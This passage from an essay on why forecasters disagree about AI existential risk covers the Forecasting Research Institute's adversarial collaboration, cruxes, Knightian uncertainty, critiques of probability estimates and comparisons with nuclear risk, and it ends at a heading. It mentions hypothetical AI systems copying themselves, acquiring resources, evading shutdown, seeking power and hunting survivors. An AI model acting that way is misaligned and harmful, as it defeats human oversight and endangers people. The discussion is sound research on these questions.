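These figures count conclusions instead of people, so they don't show that the people debating existential risk fall into two camps. Koçak and colleagues had to exclude 40 pairs in which the same speaker gave both the optimistic and the pessimistic conclusion, so at least a few guests argued both ways. Sorting arguments by attitude also removes differences of degree, because a guest who finds the risk slightly worrying and one who expects certain death could both count as pessimists. Podcast guests, like the people on the public lists of estimates, aren't a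 representative sample.

Opponents on existential risk disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, and seldom about present facts. Koçak and colleagues found that LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people can recover from failures. LeCun expects AI to develop gradually and defences to keep up with each new danger. For instance, a personal AI assistant could block manipulative messages from other AI systems much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because extremely complex software would have to run without a single error for a century or more, and humanity would get no second chance.

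This picture depends partly on the models' interpretation, because about three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise that the models had to infer. Human coders did check the results for thirty speakers. The analysis also covers what people say in public, which may not be what convinced them.

### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to try to find out why they disagreed. The eight-week project was an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds.

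The institute chose the participants because they disagreed. The sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. For the concerned group, the institute chose people it expected to put the risk above 10%. They were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

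The results therefore can't show that few people hold moderate views. The median AI expert in the tournament gave 3%, too high for the sceptical group and too low for the concerned one. Even so, the two groups' ranges nearly met after eight weeks, when the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%.

Measured in odds, the sceptics also differed enormously among themselves, and they may have agreed on little more than that the probability is low. Their final forecasts ran from 0.0001% to 2%, a factor of about 20,000 in odds, whereas the odds at the two groups' medians differed by a factor of about 200. The concerned participants' forecasts ran from 2.4% to 55%, a factor of 50 in odds.

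The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its annual economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The participants read background material and debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, they also held a video call with someone from the other side, in which they tried to summarise each other's arguments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

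These are the groups' medians on the main questions, with the gaps calculated from them:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap in points | Factor in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% | 24.9 | 333 |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 208 |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 | 47 |
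| Severe harm from AI in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.6 |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% | 2 | 1.2 |

The gap on existential catastrophe narrowed by a fifth in percentage points but hardly at all in log-odds. Most of the change came from six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts. Three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected, just after GPT-4 came out, which had little to do with the sceptics. Another did so after thinking about how many species had died out after humans arrived.

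Rosenberg and colleagues describe the groups' forecasts as closer on AI killing more than 60% of humanity than on existential catastrophe. The ratio between the forecasts was smaller, but the gap in percentage points was wider. The groups were far apart on both questions, so their disagreement wasn't only about whether a few people would survive.

### The search for evidence that would settle it

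The institute asked participants to look for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

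That sounds like proof that evidence can't reconcile the camps, but the way the institute measured cruxes would make almost any event look weak. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview, the institute's research director says that the sceptics thought METR's finding had about a 1% chance. If it happened, they would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%. Their present forecast must equal the average over both outcomes, so a negative answer would lower it only to about 0.09%:

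0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% ≈ 0.1%

The sceptics don't expect the evidence to come, but they would become ten times as worried if it did, so they aren't ignoring evidence.

The same rule limits how much any crux can narrow the gap between two people's forecasts on average. Suppose both sides think an event equally likely, and the concerned side will remain more worried whether or not it happens. Neither side can expect its own forecast to change on average, so the expected gap after they learn the outcome equals today's gap. A crux can narrow the expected gap only if they also disagree about how likely the event is. The Forecasting Research Institute makes the related point that if a single question could greatly reduce a large disagreement in expectation, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

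A moderately good crux can still change one person's forecast a lot. The institute gives the example of a concerned participant whose forecast is 25% and who considers some event 20% likely. If the event happens, the forecast falls to 6.2%, and otherwise it rises to 29.7%. At least half of the participants in each group had a crux that was roughly this informative or more so. But the two groups' cruxes were mostly different. The concerned participants cared most about progress in AI alignment, and the sceptics about lethal new technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power.

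The participants made these forecasts in spring 2023, so we can't infer from them how the same people would judge the AI agents of 2026. An incident in which agents broke out of a test environment wouldn't necessarily settle the METR crux. Karger says that an independent body would have to conclude that the models could replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation, and a single incident could show one of these abilities without the others. The sceptics might still change their forecasts after such an incident, because they told the institute that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory, but we would need new forecasts from them to know.

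### Agreement about the distant future

The two sides nearly agreed on the question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that at least one of several severe harms would happen, and the concerned participants gave 40%. The harms included extinction, a halving of the human population because of misaligned AI, and a drop in average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

According to Karger, the two groups disagree strongly about timing, but both are worried about AI in the long run. The dates they gave support him. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. But a commenter on the institute's summary asked whether the question covered futures in which people follow the advice of AI systems that truly represent their interests. Some of the 405-year difference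 may come from participants understanding the question differently.

Timing can't explain the whole gap, because the thousand-year question also covered milder outcomes. If the sceptics' 30% reflected a constant yearly risk, the risk before 2100 would be about 2.7%, more than 20 times the 0.12% they gave for existential catastrophe by then. They must therefore either expect most of the danger to come after 2100 or think that most of the possible harms would fall short of existential catastrophe.

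The sceptics' position is quite different from LeCun's or from the belief that AI is merely a tool. They put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 90%. Like the concerned participants, they defined it as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thought. Some also considered their own forecasts alarming. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote.

The remaining disagreement was about what would happen once such systems existed. The groups disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass humans at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. These views rested on broader assumptions. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from what happened to less intelligent species after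 more intelligent ones arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans reached them. The concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

These starting points are the best evidence that there are two opposed views of AI. The two groups use different base rates. The sceptics count the times civilisation faced a new technology and survived, while the concerned participants count the species that met a cleverer rival. Data on either record can't show which one AI belongs to. But because the institute picked participants from opposite ends of the debate, we don't know how many people combine the two views, and someone who gave weight to both records could arrive at almost any estimate in between.

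### Why discussion changed so few minds

The 2022 tournament may have ended in deadlock because the superforecasters had never properly considered the case for AI risk. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested that a few months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, might not be enough to do so. The adversarial collaboration tested this idea fairly directly. The sceptics read the arguments, discussed them for weeks and could summarise them well, yet their median estimate moved by 0.02 percentage points. This result also counts against Field's suggestion that unfamiliarity explains much of the scepticism, at least among careful forecasters.

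Karger and colleagues offer a psychological explanation for why the two sides in the tournament didn't move closer. Four months of discussion should have narrowed the gap if both sides were weighing the evidence impartially. But people may look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when nobody will ever be able to prove them wrong, as with forecasts about 2100 rather than next year. In support, Karger and colleagues note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts and also overestimated other participants' long-range AI forecasts.

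The pattern of extreme long-term forecasts isn't strong evidence for this explanation, because someone who honestly believes that AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses humans would also give a low forecast for the next few years and a high one for 2100. The misjudgement of other people's views is better evidence, since it suggests that worried participants had spent much of their time among people who agreed with them. Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster who was more worried than most, wrote that after so long on the website LessWrong he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people still regarded recent AI progress as hype, and that he "was unprepared to explain" why he disagreed.

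In the collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. This could be conformity, but the institute thinks it more likely that participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence. Either way, people who listen to one another can form a cluster even if they know the same things as people outside it.

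People who are new to the subject change their minds more easily. Among the 15 members of the Harvard audience who had heard only a little about AI risk, 60% gave a higher estimate after about an hour of talk and discussion, and none gave a lower one. Of the 32 who had already heard a great deal, 22% raised their estimate. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. Soares gave the talk, and some listeners may have felt pressure to agree, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But the pattern fits what happened in the tournament and the collaboration, where participants had already formed a view before discussion began.

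### Whether either side forecasts better

If one side had been more accurate on questions we can already check, it would be reasonable to trust that side's long-term forecasts more. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a follow-up to the tournament, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate on these questions. Participants' accuracy was also not significantly correlated with how high they put the long-term risks.

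On AI progress alone, the experts did better. Both groups expected too little, but the superforecasters were further off:

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
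| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, so together they favour the experts' view of AI progress by much less than the factor of about 65 that four independent tests would give.

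A general optimism about technology might also explain the experts' advantage. Experts also expected faster progress in green technology than superforecasters did, but those forecasts were less accurate. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Different specialists may have answered the climate and AI questions, so this is only weak evidence.

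The short-run questions also limit the comparison. Many were about slow developments or unlikely events that didn't happen, and individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and another that extended the current trend. Skill at such questions may have little to do with judging a technology that could behave in unfamiliar ways.

One of the tournament questions that resolve in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, the experts would again have forecast the speed of AI progress better than the superforecasters. This would be weaker evidence about the danger, because the sceptics in the collaboration already expected powerful AI this century and still put the chance of an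 existential catastrophe near one in a thousand.

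## The view that no single probability is justified

The questions in the adversarial collaboration required both sides to give exact numbers, but perhaps the evidence doesn't support 0.12%, 20%, or any other single figure. Estimates would then vary because people have to choose a number without evidence that singles one out.

### Knight's distinction and Ellsberg's urn

Economists trace this idea to Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which describes three types of probability. A gambler can calculate the chance of rolling a six from the symmetry of the die. An insurer can't calculate the chance of a house fire that way, but can count past fires. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because the decision is too unlike any other for past cases to be much use. The manufacturer's probability is only an estimate. Knight called measurable uncertainty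 "risk" and kept "uncertainty" for the kind people can't measure, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty.

Knight thought that people in the manufacturer's position form an estimate and also judge how far to trust it. In his view, what people do depends as much on that judgement as on the estimate. A single percentage for AI extinction leaves out how far to trust it.

Forty years later, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gave examples in which the distinction changes what people choose. In one, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and you win $100 if you bet on its colour. Would you rather bet on red or on black? And would you rather bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow"?

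Many people choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second, because they know how many balls would win. But no set of probabilities fits both choices:

P(red) > P(black)

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides of the second line gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first. Ellsberg concluded that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even roughly. People chose deliberately and followed a consistent rule, so he didn't regard their choices as careless.

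*Imprecise probability* is the formal version of this idea. It represents a belief by every probability that the evidence allows, so the bets on the urn look like this:

| Bet | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Someone who judges each bet by its lowest probability of winning will choose red over black, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", as Ellsberg described.

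When new evidence arrives, Bayes' rule applies to every probability in the range. Suppose a person's range for an AI catastrophe is 10–90%, and they learn something with a likelihood ratio of ten. Their range becomes 53–99%, which is narrower in percentage points, but the odds at the top are still 81 times the odds at the bottom. That ratio would shrink only if the evidence counted for more at one end of the range than at the other. A person may therefore learn a good deal and still be unable to settle on a single probability.

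### The case against using the numbers in policy

In their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to governments basing policy on these estimates. They don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability, or to forecasting AI extinction as an academic exercise. But a government that restricts the open release of AI models, for example, deprives people who would benefit from them, and owes those people an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic, and think all of them fail for AI.

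One way to justify a probability is to count past cases. This works well for car insurance, where Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of dataset might change an estimate by 20%. It works less well in politics. Before 2015, a Greek exit from the euro had no precedent, but forecasters could compare it with other failed negotiations or with countries leaving other international agreements. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

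A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a model of how the event would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor give asteroid impacts as an example of a risk to humanity for which this works. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin world agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is an attempt to use the amount of computation in the human brain to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor consider its assumptions much weaker than those of the asteroid model, and it doesn't address loss of control.

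That leaves personal judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the 2022 tournament, where the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts for extinction ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. The forecasters' written reasons contained only speculation that anyone might offer, with no quantitative models that could have settled the disagreement.

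A forecaster with an excellent record might still deserve trust without giving reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to this argument with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and a second also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. They forecast separate sets of events, whose true probabilities are evenly distributed between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts we would need to be 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster score better.

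Let ε be the second forecaster's minimum of 1%. Only a fraction ε of the events have a true probability below it, and the second forecaster loses little on each. The average difference between the forecasters' scores is about ε² under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and about ε³ under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. Individual scores vary by far more than these differences, with a variance of about 0.1. Over N forecasts, random variation in the average shrinks to √(0.1/N), which must be well below the average difference to tell the forecasters apart. N must therefore be around 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, for the logarithmic score, and around 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, for the Brier score.

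These numbers are so large mainly because 99% of the questions aren't about rare events. If we asked only about rare events, we could detect the second forecaster's error with far fewer questions. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the true chance is one in a million, a few hundred questions could show that an estimate of 1% is too high, but it would take about 30,000 to show the same for an estimate of 1 in 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection to track records is stronger. Someone who is good at forecasting elections, or even rare events in general, may have no skill at forecasting what superintelligent AI would do.

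They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and those who worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. They concede that there are also reasons to suspect the estimates are too low, but they leave those reasons out because they think people who want restrictions should have to justify their numbers. Placing the burden of proof on those people doesn't make the risk any smaller.

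A commenter on the essay replied that uncertainty is a problem for both sides of the debate. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, and the commenter asked whether the policies should also do good if the risk were high.

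Another commenter thought probabilities were useless for AI policy because it is hard to define a future in which nobody tries to prevent a disaster, a difficulty Christiano also found. Climate scientists, by contrast, can compare a policy with a future in which nobody cuts emissions.

### Disagreement is not the same as doubt

How much forecasters disagree is different from how unsure each of them is, but Narayanan and Kapoor treat the spread of estimates as a sign that nobody can justify one. If half of a hundred forecasters were sure that the risk is 0.1% and the other half were sure that it is 30%, their estimates would be far apart even though none of them was in doubt. If all hundred could instead defend anything from 0.1% to 30%, they might still all write 3% because a well-known philosopher once did, even though none of them thought that 3% was justified.

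A careful person who learns that equally well-informed people disagree widely may become less sure of their own estimate. But forecasts can also vary widely when the evidence does support a number. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite asteroids as a risk that scientists can estimate, yet the tournament's forecasts for natural causes varied far more than those for nuclear war.

If people doubt their own numbers, some of the spread in estimates could come from how they reduce a range to a single figure. Suppose someone thinks the risk lies between one in a million and 10%, and considers every order of magnitude in between equally likely. The mean is 0.87% but the median is 0.03%, so two people with the same beliefs could give answers that differ by a factor of 27. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the usual scoring rules reward people for reporting the mean, though the median may be closer to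 what we would call their true belief.

### How unsure individuals are

To test this view, we need to know how wide each person's own range is, and some people have published theirs. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gave 10–90% in 2023. Irving used to give the same range and now gives its midpoint, 50%. The single number looks more definite, but he may be no surer than before. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave about 5–50% in an interview published in 2011.

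Other ranges mean something different. Lists of estimates give 10–90% for Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy. The range comes from a 2022 essay in which he supposed that transformative AI would arrive very soon, and said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. He considered estimates outside that range overconfident. This is close to imprecise probability, in which a range contains the numbers that the evidence doesn't rule out, but it applies only if transformative AI arrives soon. Aaronson's 5–50% depends on how one defines doom, so the range is wide at least partly because the question is vague.

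Participants in the adversarial collaboration had to give exact figures, but Rosenberg and colleagues report that they often stressed how speculative their forecasts felt and how little confidence they had in them. One sceptic began at 0.000001%, or one in 100 million, then estimated that events in the next seven years had about a 50% chance of changing this forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. If you expect to raise your forecast later, it is probably too low now, so the sceptic multiplied it by ten. The sceptic later multiplied it by ten again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic", after endless internal debate about the right number of zeros.

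Another sceptic meant to enter one in a million but typed one in ten million, and noticed only while revising the answer to a different question. A tenfold error is evidently easy to overlook in numbers this small.

The concerned participants were also unsure of some answers. They considered how their estimates of existential catastrophe would change if, by 2030, AI systems had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. When they spent about ten minutes on the question, this was one of the developments that would have raised their estimates the most. When they spent about an hour on it, the median participant said it would lower the estimate from 28.4% to 17%. One participant would have gone to 90%, and another to 6%.

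These examples are evidence of doubt, but changing one's mind isn't quite the same as holding a range, since someone could hold one exact probability on Monday and another on Tuesday. The sceptic who argued about zeros seems not to have held an exact probability at all.

We can compare the width of these ranges with the spread between people:

| | Range | Factor in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | 5–50% | 19 |
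| Leike | 10–90% | 81 |
| The sceptic who argued about zeros | 0.000001–0.0001% | 100 |
| Carlsmith, with low and high values for his premises | 0.1–40% | 666 |
| Tournament participants, 5th to 95th percentile | 0.00009–37% | 625,000 |

Carlsmith's range, the widest of the individual ones, spans nearly three orders of magnitude in odds, compared with nearly six for the tournament. People who publish ranges may be unusually unsure or unusually honest, so we can't infer from this small group what is typical. But if their ranges are typical, an individual's uncertainty is at most about half as wide as the tournament's spread on the log-odds scale.

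Some of the ranges also do not overlap. Leike's lowest value, 10%, is ten times the tournament's median forecast and 100,000 times the sceptic's highest figure, one in a million. People who thought the evidence left everything open between one in a million and 90% should give roughly that range, but people give much narrower ranges that differ from one another. Much of the spread therefore comes from people disagreeing about which numbers are reasonable.

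### What a choice reveals about a probability

Bayesians, who hold that a rational person's beliefs can always take the form of probabilities, reply to Knight that we have to act, and that our choices show how probable we think things are. A government that refuses to spend $1 billion on a measure that would certainly prevent a $1 trillion disaster is acting as if the disaster had less than a 0.1% chance of happening, even if it says it has no probability in mind.

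*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Risk managers regularly work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative judgements. They have nothing better to use when they must choose between options, one of which is doing nothing.

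This shows that we can't avoid taking a position on AI risk, but not that the position amounts to a single number. The government's refusal implies only that its probability is below 0.1%, which could mean 0.09% or one in a billion. To work out an exact probability, we would need to see many consistent choices. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that choices that obey certain postulates determine exact probabilities, but Ellsberg's urn shows that people's choices sometimes violate those postulates. Savage thought a reasonable person would want to follow them. Ellsberg replied that many reasonable people don't want to in situations like the urn.

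Some economists doubted early on that Knight's distinction is of much use. A footnote in Ellsberg's paper quotes Kenneth Arrow, who wrote in 1951 that Knight's uncertainties are surprisingly similar to ordinary probabilities, and that people react to them much as they react to risks.

Bayesians can also explain the difference between red and black without using ranges, by averaging over everything the urn might contain. If every number of black balls from 0 to 60 is equally likely, the average is 30, so the probability of black is 1/3, the same as for red. The two probabilities differ in how they respond to evidence. If someone draws a black ball and puts it back, the probability that the next ball is black rises from 33% to 45%, while the probability of red stays at 33% because we already knew how many red balls there were.

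An AI researcher could likewise treat a 10% estimate as a reasonable basis for decisions today, even though the estimate might change a lot next year. This answers Knight's point that a probability alone doesn't show how much we trust it. However, the weights are hard to choose. Treating all 61 possible urns as equally likely seems fair, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways advanced AI might turn out.

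### Allowing for error in the argument

The simplest kind of averaging uses only two cases, one in which the argument behind an estimate is sound and one in which it isn't. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed it for very unlikely disasters, such as the fear that the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the Earth. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

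P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. We think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the chance of disaster, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster happened, a mistake in the report would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

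Mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which suggests that, if every journal came under as much scrutiny as the leading ones, between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would end in retraction. In hospitals, about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose. An argument can also fail because its theory or its model is wrong, even if the arithmetic is right. The chance that all three are adequate is

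P(theory) × P(model given theory) × P(calculation)

Now take a sceptic who puts extinction from AI at one in a million. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the sceptic's argument is wrong, and that the risk is 5% if it is:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05%

The estimate rises by a factor of 500. For a pessimist at 95%, with a 10% chance of error and the same 5% risk in that case, the change is much smaller:

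0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86, or 86%

Even with ten times the sceptic's chance of error, the pessimist's estimate falls by only nine percentage points. A small chance of error can multiply a tiny estimate many times over but can't lower a large one by much. For the chance of survival, the pessimist's estimate is the tiny one. Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.999999% leaves a survival chance of one in 100 million. A 1% chance that he is wrong, with a 5% risk in that case, raises the survival chance to nearly 1% and lowers his estimate to 99.05%.

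An obvious objection is that the 5% is itself a guess. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the risk in the case where the argument fails is generally even harder to judge than the chance of failure. Narayanan and Kapoor take this further, arguing that no model can tell us how likely the model itself is to be wrong, so anyone who allows for this is guessing. The sceptic's result does depend heavily on the two guesses:

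| Chance that the argument is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | One in a million becomes | 95% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0002% | 94.1% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.05% | 94.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 94.6% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 86.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 90.5% |

The sceptic's estimate could be anywhere from 0.0002% to 5%, a factor of about 25,000. We can't use the formula to determine the probability, but we can use it to work out what a sceptic has to believe. Someone who admits a 1% chance that their argument is wrong can keep an estimate near one in a million only if they think the risk would be no more than about 1 in 10,000 even if the argument failed. One way to defend such a low estimate is to find a second argument independent of the first. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000.

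Some forecasters already make an allowance of this kind. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration had been "hedging up", partly because the events were too far away for them to have any idea what would happen. When they multiplied the probabilities of the steps in Carlsmith's argument, the result was about a hundredth of their 0.2% forecast. They then lowered the forecast to 0.1%, which was still about 50 times the calculated figure.

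If nobody in the tournament had made such an allowance, adding one would greatly reduce the spread. With a 1% chance of error and a 5% risk in that case, the ratio of the 95th to the 5th percentile for AI would fall from 393,000 to about 730. The same assumptions would reduce the nuclear war ratio from 5,650 to about 80. But 5% seems high for extinction from nuclear war, and which risk has the wider spread depends on this guess. With 0.1% instead, the nuclear ratio would fall only to about 2,300, and nuclear war would have a wider spread than AI.

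### Whether nuclear war and pandemics are different

Knight thought that statistics and estimates differ in degree, since everything can be compared with something. Narayanan and Kapoor also call the lack of comparable cases for AI a difference of degree. They contrast AI with car accidents, political events and asteroids, but their tests apply just as well to nuclear war and pandemics.

The historical record and the models give little support for any probability of extinction from nuclear war or a pandemic, because neither extends to events that kill everyone. The evidence is even thinner for engineered pathogens, since nobody has ever used one to cause a global disaster. Track records are no more useful here than they are for AI. A government that acted only on probabilities it could justify to a sceptic would have to set aside every estimate of extinction from nuclear war or an engineered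 pathogen.

Nuclear wars and pandemics would still be worth preventing, because even smaller ones are bad enough, and the probabilities of those smaller ones rest partly on experience. With AI, even the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity depends on judgements about systems that nobody has built. The AI estimate therefore relies on judgement from the first step, while the nuclear estimate relies mainly on judgement only in its later steps.

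That may be part of why the nuclear forecasts are closer together. But their 95th percentile is still 5,650 times their 5th, which is far more disagreement than we would expect about something people can measure. Researchers could find out whether individuals are also more unsure about AI by asking the same people for a range, as well as a single number, for each of the three risks.

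## Whether AI still ranks first

Two people can disagree a hundredfold about the risk from AI and still agree that it is larger than the risk from nuclear war. If most forecasters agree on the order, the wide spread in AI estimates matters less for ranking. In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and specialists ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction by 2100. Neither group ranked it first for extinction by 2030, and superforecasters ranked nuclear war above AI for catastrophes at every date.

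### The order by date and severity

The medians in this table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* and from a post on AI risk that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute's staff. The 88 superforecasters rated both risks. The last two columns show ratings of AI by about 30 AI experts and of nuclear war by 13 nuclear experts.

| | Superforecasters on AI | Superforecasters on nuclear war | AI experts on AI | Nuclear experts on nuclear war |
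|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 1.1% | 0.12% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 3% | 0.55% |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.35% | 1% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 1.83% | 5% | 3.4% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 12% | 8% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but that AI was three times as likely as nuclear war to do so by 2050 and five times as likely by 2100. Some accounts of the tournament say the superforecasters still considered nuclear war the more likely cause by 2050, which is inconsistent with these figures. Hadshar overstates the difference between AI and nuclear war, calling it roughly an order of magnitude for both 2050 and 2100.

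In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, recommends checking whether any conclusion that relies on these forecasts holds with either group's numbers. AI's first place for extinction by 2100 does, because AI leads by a factor of about five in both groups' forecasts. Its rank for catastrophe by 2100 depends on the group, because superforecasters put nuclear war ahead by almost two to one, while AI leads by three to two in the specialists' figures. Karger adds that both groups could be wrong, so a ranking that holds with both sets of numbers isn't necessarily right.

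The specialists' figures are also less comparable than they look, because each group estimated the risk from its own subject. If AI experts overestimate that risk more than nuclear experts do, AI's lead in the last two columns is too large.

Some participants were especially good at predicting what others would forecast, and the Forecasting Research Institute suspects that this skill may go with accuracy. The 16 superforecasters who did this best gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, just above the 0.074% that all superforecasters gave for nuclear war. But the institute found that people with this skill gave lower estimates for every risk. Their nuclear estimates were probably lower too, so this group may still have rated AI the larger risk.

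### Why severity changes the order

Dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast gives a rough estimate of how often forecasters expect a catastrophe to end in extinction. For superforecasters' forecasts by 2100, this ratio is 18% for AI, 2% for nuclear war and 1% for engineered pathogens. Superforecasters consider a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI catastrophe, but they think an AI catastrophe is much more likely to end in extinction.

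Astral Codex Ten suggests that this is because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors, whereas people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive the explosions and probably any nuclear winter. Participants with low AI forecasts objected that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Someone who accepts this objection might still think an AI catastrophe quite likely, but would have much less reason to rank AI first as an extinction risk.

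The nuclear figure depends heavily on nuclear winter. Some tournament participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter. Others doubted that a global war would, and a few suspected that arms control campaigners had exaggerated the effect. If the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is 4%, as the superforecasters estimated, more than 9.5% of such catastrophes would have to end in extinction for nuclear war to overtake AI. The superforecasters' medians imply that about 2% would, and the nuclear experts' medians imply 7%. A forecaster somewhat more pessimistic about nuclear winter than the nuclear experts could reasonably rank nuclear war first.

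### Where pandemics come

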